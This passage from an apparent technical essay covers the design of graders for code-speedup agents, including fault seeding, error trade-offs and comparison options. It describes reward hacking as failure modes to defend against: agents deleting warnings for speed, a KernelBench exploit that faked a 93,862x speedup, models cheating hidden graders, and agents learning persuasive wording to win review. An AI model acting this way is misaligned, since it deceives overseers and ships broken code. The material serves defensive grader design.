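| Exact stderr text | 4 points | 20 points | 28 | 7.5 |
| Category and count of warnings | 3.5 points | 2 points | 3.2 | 0.86 |

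At $p = 0.15$, a batch of 1,000 rewrites contains 150 harmful ones and 850 acceptable ones. Comparing exact text catches 6 more of the harmful rewrites but rejects 170 more of the acceptable ones, so it is worthwhile only if accepting a harmful rewrite is over 28 times as bad as rejecting an acceptable one. Comparing category and count is worthwhile if it is more than about 3.2 times as bad.

Both comparators use the same channel, yet their thresholds differ almost ninefold. Switching to exact text is an even worse choice for a maintainer who already compares category and count. The text determines both, so comparing it rejects everything the looser comparator rejects, and the switch adds only half a point of catches but 18 points of false alarms. The threshold for that switch is 204 at $p = 0.15$.

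If training pushes the agent towards behaviours that the grader doesn't compare, $p$ may rise. At $p = 0.40$, comparing the exact text would be worthwhile if a miss were more than 7.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and comparing category and count would be worthwhile even if a miss were slightly less bad than a false alarm. The agent may also start to break different things, which changes $\Delta_{\text{catch}}$, so the maintainer has to measure it again on recent rewrites.

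The counts behind the thresholds can be small. Suppose the 3.5 points come from 7 of 200 seeded breakages and the 2 points from 10 of 500 acceptable rewrites. The 95% confidence intervals then run from about 1.7 to 7.0 points and from 1.1 to 3.6 points. Combining the extremes puts the threshold between 0.9 and 12. That uncertainty doesn't matter if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but if it is five times as bad, the maintainer needs more rewrites.

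The mix of seeded breakages also affects the answer. Warnings will look indispensable if half of the breakages are deleted warnings. The maintainer should sample the agent's rewrites and weight the seeded breakages to match the kinds of damage found there. A skipped disk write that loses orders is also much worse than a missing progress message, so the left-hand side of the rule should multiply the frequency of each kind of breakage by its harm and add the results.

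In deployment, a false alarm mostly wastes the speedup and the time someone spends investigating. In training, a first check is whether binding the new observable raises $J$, which measures how much learning signal remains after random errors. Each extra percentage point of breakages caught raises $J$ by 0.01, and each extra percentage point of false alarms lowers it by the same amount. Binding the exact text would lower $J$ by 0.16, while binding category and count would raise it by 0.015. This check understates the value of catching a breakage that the agent could learn to repeat.

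### Choosing what to observe with seeded faults

Software testers have faced a similar choice, and most check only a program's outputs. A flight-control program can have hundreds of internal variables, and a tester who checks one may have to work out its expected value by hand for every test.

*Automated Oracle Creation Support* (Staats, Gay and Heimdahl, 2012) describes a way to choose the variables automatically. The method makes many copies of the program, each with one small seeded fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. It runs the tests on the original and every copy and records which variables differ. It first chooses the variable that reveals the most faults, then repeatedly adds the one that reveals the most faults not yet revealed. The fourth step of the procedure above also counts only unrevealed faults, to avoid picking two variables that reveal the same ones. The paper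 suggests stopping when another variable improves fault detection by less than 5% or 2.5%.

On four avionics systems, checking the chosen variables usually revealed 5–30% more faults than checking the same number of variables selected by the standard approach, which takes outputs first. The largest gain was 145.8%.

Gay, Staats and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Automated Oracle Data Selection Support* with more kinds of tests and two more systems, both parts of an infusion pump, a device that delivers drugs to patients. They seeded about 250 faults in each system, used 125 to choose which variables to check, and tested the choice on the others. Checking the chosen variables instead of the outputs commonly found up to 50% more faults. The largest gain was 1,435%, on the pump's infusion manager with a single variable. A gain that large is possible only if the output it replaced had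 found fewer than 7% of the faults, so the figure reflects the weak baseline as much as the method. With five variables, the same as the infusion manager's number of outputs, the gain was about 45% for tests designed to cover the code's structure.

The benefit depended heavily on the inputs. For tests that covered the written requirements, choosing variables this way brought almost no improvement and sometimes did harm. Those tests were longer, which gave a fault more time to reach an output. Longer workloads could also reduce a code-improvement grader's need for extra observables when a fault eventually corrupts a result. They would not help with a deleted warning, which never affects the returned value.

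The method's main weakness is that changing an operator doesn't imitate leaving something out, and several of the real faults in the infusion pump were missing behaviour. This is more serious for a speed grader than for an avionics tester, because an agent rewarded for speed has a reason to leave things out. A maintainer should therefore seed breakages mostly by deleting code. Gay and colleagues also suggest learning from faults in a program's past versions. For a speed grader, the best of these would be bugs introduced by old performance patches.

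Neither experiment measured false alarms, because neither included harmless rewrites. The method therefore had no penalty for choosing internal variables. On one of the flight-guidance systems, tests of the code's structure led it to choose ten internal variables and leave out the only output. A speed grader that copied this choice would reject most optimizations, since they change internal values. The grader can use the same ranking method, but it should consider only behaviours visible outside the program and subtract a penalty for false alarms from each candidate's score. Gay and colleagues already allow weights that make a variable less likely to be chosen when its expected value is hard to specify.

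Their experiments also suggest how many breakages to seed. In most cases, results stopped improving somewhere between 62 and 100 faults.

### Reducing both kinds of error

*OASIs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool, also called OASIs, that tests assertions for both false alarms and missed faults. An assertion is a condition inside a program that must hold whenever the program reaches it. To find a false alarm, the tool searches for an input on which the unchanged program violates the assertion. To find a missed fault, it seeds faults and looks for one that changes a variable without violating the assertion.

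For example, a function returns the larger of two numbers, and its assertion requires the result to be at least as large as both. OASIs seeds a fault that reverses the sign of the first number. For −1 and −110, the function now returns 1 instead of −1, and the assertion still holds because 1 is larger than both inputs. The repaired assertion also requires the result to equal one of the two inputs.

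A person makes each repair and runs the tool again until it finds nothing more, which usually takes one to three rounds. In *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2019), the share of seeded faults that the assertions detected rose from 50.1% to 98.4%. The first author, who knew the tool well, made the repairs.

Other people found the work much harder. The same paper reports that 39 participants, mostly master's students, judged whether an assertion could raise a false alarm, could miss a fault, or was sound. They were right in 29% of 234 judgments, or 37% excluding "don't know" answers, which is hardly better than guessing among three options. The six professional developers in the group reached 47%. In a second study with 29 other people, those who used OASIs completely repaired 33% of the assertions, compared with 21% for those without it. *GAssert*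 (2021) describes a fully automated successor, motivated by how difficult people find these repairs.

These results give a grader's maintainer good reason to judge a comparator by running it on known rewrites instead of by reading it. OASIs searches for false alarms before missed faults, and a maintainer can do the same by running the acceptable optimizations first. If the comparator rejects one, the maintainer should inspect that rewrite before loosening the comparator. Jahangirova and colleagues warn that an apparent false alarm can be a real bug, and their experiments uncovered four such bugs in a widely used Java mathematics library.

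### Alternatives to a yes-or-no decision

A grader has several options between treating an observable as fully binding and ignoring it, and each gives the agent a different incentive.

**Hard rejection** suits behaviours where a difference nearly always means damage, such as the returned prices. The agent can't trade correctness for speed, because a wrong answer gets no reward however fast it is. The weakness is that the agent also loses its entire reward on a false alarm, and a reworded message is penalised as heavily as a corrupted table.

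**A graded penalty** lowers the reward by an amount that depends on the observable. False alarms then do less damage, but the agent still gains from changing an observable whenever the extra speedup exceeds the penalty. In the earlier example, deleting the price function's logs and warnings gave a speedup of 1.67. With a penalty of 0.2, the agent still earns 1.47, compared with 1 for leaving the program alone. The penalty would have to exceed 0.67 to remove the incentive, and a penalty that large would amount to rejection.

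Rewards that simply combine speed and correctness have caused problems in training. When Chambon and colleagues rewarded shorter running times directly on their improved tests, scores that counted both speed and correctness rose by 15%, but the rate of correct solutions fell by 2–4%. Graded penalties are safest for things users would trade for speed, such as some extra memory or a few more read requests.

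**Declared changes** are a third option. The agent lists every observable behaviour it changed on purpose, and the grader compares the list with its recordings. The grader rejects any undeclared difference that isn't already permitted and sends declared differences for review. This separates accidental changes from deliberate ones and shows the reviewer which behaviours to check.

An agent that declares its own behaviour changes may learn to describe them persuasively. If a reviewer tends to approve changes described as "removing redundant diagnostics", training will favour that description whether or not it is true. Language-model graders have already rewarded stock phrases in other experiments. An agent could also declare every possible change as a precaution. A fixed form, in which the agent can enter only which observable changed, on which inputs, and the old and new values, reduces both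 problems. The grader can check these entries by running the code and penalize declared changes that never occur. This scheme is a proposal, and an agent might still find a way to exploit it.

**Review of differences** leaves the doubtful cases to a person or a model. Kachroo and colleagues allow for this in FEAgent's verdicts, which can be "unclear" as well as "equivalent" or "inequivalent". When a patch adds behaviour that the reference lacks, FEAgent does not decide whether the addition is an improvement, which is judged from the task description or by a human reviewer.

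Let $r$ be the probability that a rewrite with this difference is harmful. Accepting the rewrite has an expected loss of $r\,C_{\text{miss}}$, and rejecting it has an expected loss of $(1-r)\,C_{\text{alarm}}$. A reliable review is worthwhile if the effort it takes, measured in the same units, is less than the smaller of these losses. If $r = 0.13$ and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss is 1.3 false alarms for accepting and 0.87 for rejecting, so a review is worthwhile if its effort is equivalent to less than 0.87 of a false alarm.

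Reviewers also make mistakes. Jahangirova and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which developers judged automatically generated statements about a program. On average, the developers accepted 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect statements and rejected 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct ones.

Requiring evidence from running the code should make review more reliable. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent examine solutions that had passed a benchmark's tests. For each suspected fault, the agent wrote a test that the reference solution passed and the examined solution failed. A second model checked whether the task required the tested behaviour, without inferring requirements from the reference solution. The method rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing solutions (34.4%). A cheaper version reviewed a random sample and reused the resulting tests on other solutions to the same task.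 On three of the five benchmarks, it found 72.4% of the failures that the full method found, at 15.4% of the cost.

In a speed grader, the written specification would replace the task description as the authority.

**Withheld checks** are tests kept secret from the agent so that it can't write code that fits only those tests. In one KernelBench task, agents that could read the grader's code found an exploit that slowed down the reference program and produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. No agent found the exploit in 49 attempts without access to the grader's code.

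Secrecy doesn't fully prevent cheating, however. Zhong and colleagues found that frontier models could cheat on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) without seeing the grader. In training, the rewards also reveal information about hidden checks. And a grader that hides its observables will penalize honest work, because an agent can't take care to preserve a behaviour it doesn't know matters. A reasonable compromise is to tell the agent which observables bind and how the grader compares them, but to withhold the inputs. The agent then knows that it must preserve the warnings, but not which files will contain malformed rows.

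For most repositories, I would combine these options, reserving hard rejection for changes to return values, exceptions and requests that modify state, setting a budget for memory, and requiring declarations for changes to logs and warnings.

### Fixing the specification and revising it

The specification and penalties should stay fixed during an assessment. Adjustments made after seeing the results may each be reasonable, but together they fit the grader to the rewrites graded first.

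A maintainer who measures catches on the same breakages used to choose the observables will overestimate how many other breakages they will catch, sometimes badly. Gay and colleagues compared variables chosen using the faults in the final test with variables chosen using other faults. On one cockpit display system, with one type of structural test, the first group revealed at least twice as many of the final test's faults. On the other five systems, the advantage was at most 22%.

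Kachroo and colleagues similarly calibrate FEAgent's confidence scores on a separate set of cases and freeze the calibration before the test. They also fix in advance the maximum risk of wrongly calling two programs equivalent, and use that limit to choose the acceptance threshold.

Yao and colleagues argue that fixed tests can't judge agents that adapt to them, and that graders must adapt as well. Their method adds tests while keeping the task's requirements the same, so it is compatible with a fixed specification. A speed grader can likewise add inputs from the admissible set $D$ during a training run without changing what it compares. It should still run each new input on the original code and on known acceptable rewrites first.

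Changes to the observables or comparators can wait for a planned point between runs, unless the grader is rewarding serious damage. Good reasons to revise them include:

- a review of accepted rewrites finds a kind of breakage that the grader misses
- the false-alarm rate rises on newly approved rewrites
- the estimated value of $p$ moves an observable across its threshold
- someone starts to depend on a behaviour, for example by adding an alarm that reads the warnings.

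Recording more observables than the grader binds makes changes in unbound behaviour easier to notice. If the average number of warnings falls by half during training, the agent may have learned to remove them, even though no rewrite has failed. The maintainer should give each revision of the grader a version number and regrade a sample of old rewrites, because scores from two versions aren't directly comparable.

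Zhong and colleagues show that repeated revision can work, with limits. They asked a stronger model to carry out exploits that other people had published. After the revisions, the attacks' success rate fell from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal Bench, whose command-line tasks have more varied graders.

### Grading the three rewrites

Suppose the shop's maintainer has looked for people and programs that depend on the price function. An alarm reads the warnings and goes off when too many rows are malformed. Nobody reads the per-row log lines, and the currency service charges for each request.

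The specification holds exchange rates constant within a run. Its inputs include requests for a single file and sequences in which the file changes between two requests. The returned table and the exception types must match the original's exactly, and the warnings must report the same malformed rows. Routine log lines may change. The rewrite may make fewer requests to the currency service, but it must not request any currency that the original doesn't.

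| Comparison | Rewrite A | Rewrite B | Rewrite C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table from the first request | same | same | same |
| Table after the file changes | same | same | out of date |
| Malformed rows reported | same | none | none after the first request |
| Currencies requested | same | same | none after the first request, which is allowed |
| Verdict | accept | reject | reject |

Rewrite A passes every comparison and earns its full speedup, measured on a first request.

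Rewrite B fails because the alarm would stop working. Even if its agent had declared the missing warnings redundant, a reviewer who knew about the alarm would reject the rewrite. Restoring the 12 warnings would add very little runtime, so the agent could keep almost all of any speedup from other changes.

Rewrite C fails when the grader edits the file between two requests. Its agent could fix the cache by making it check whether the file's contents have changed and repeat the stored warnings whenever it returns the stored table. The grader would then accept the rewrite.

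If an auditor needed a record of the exchange rate applied to each product, the per-row log lines would be binding. Rewrite A would then fail because it logs a single summary line instead.
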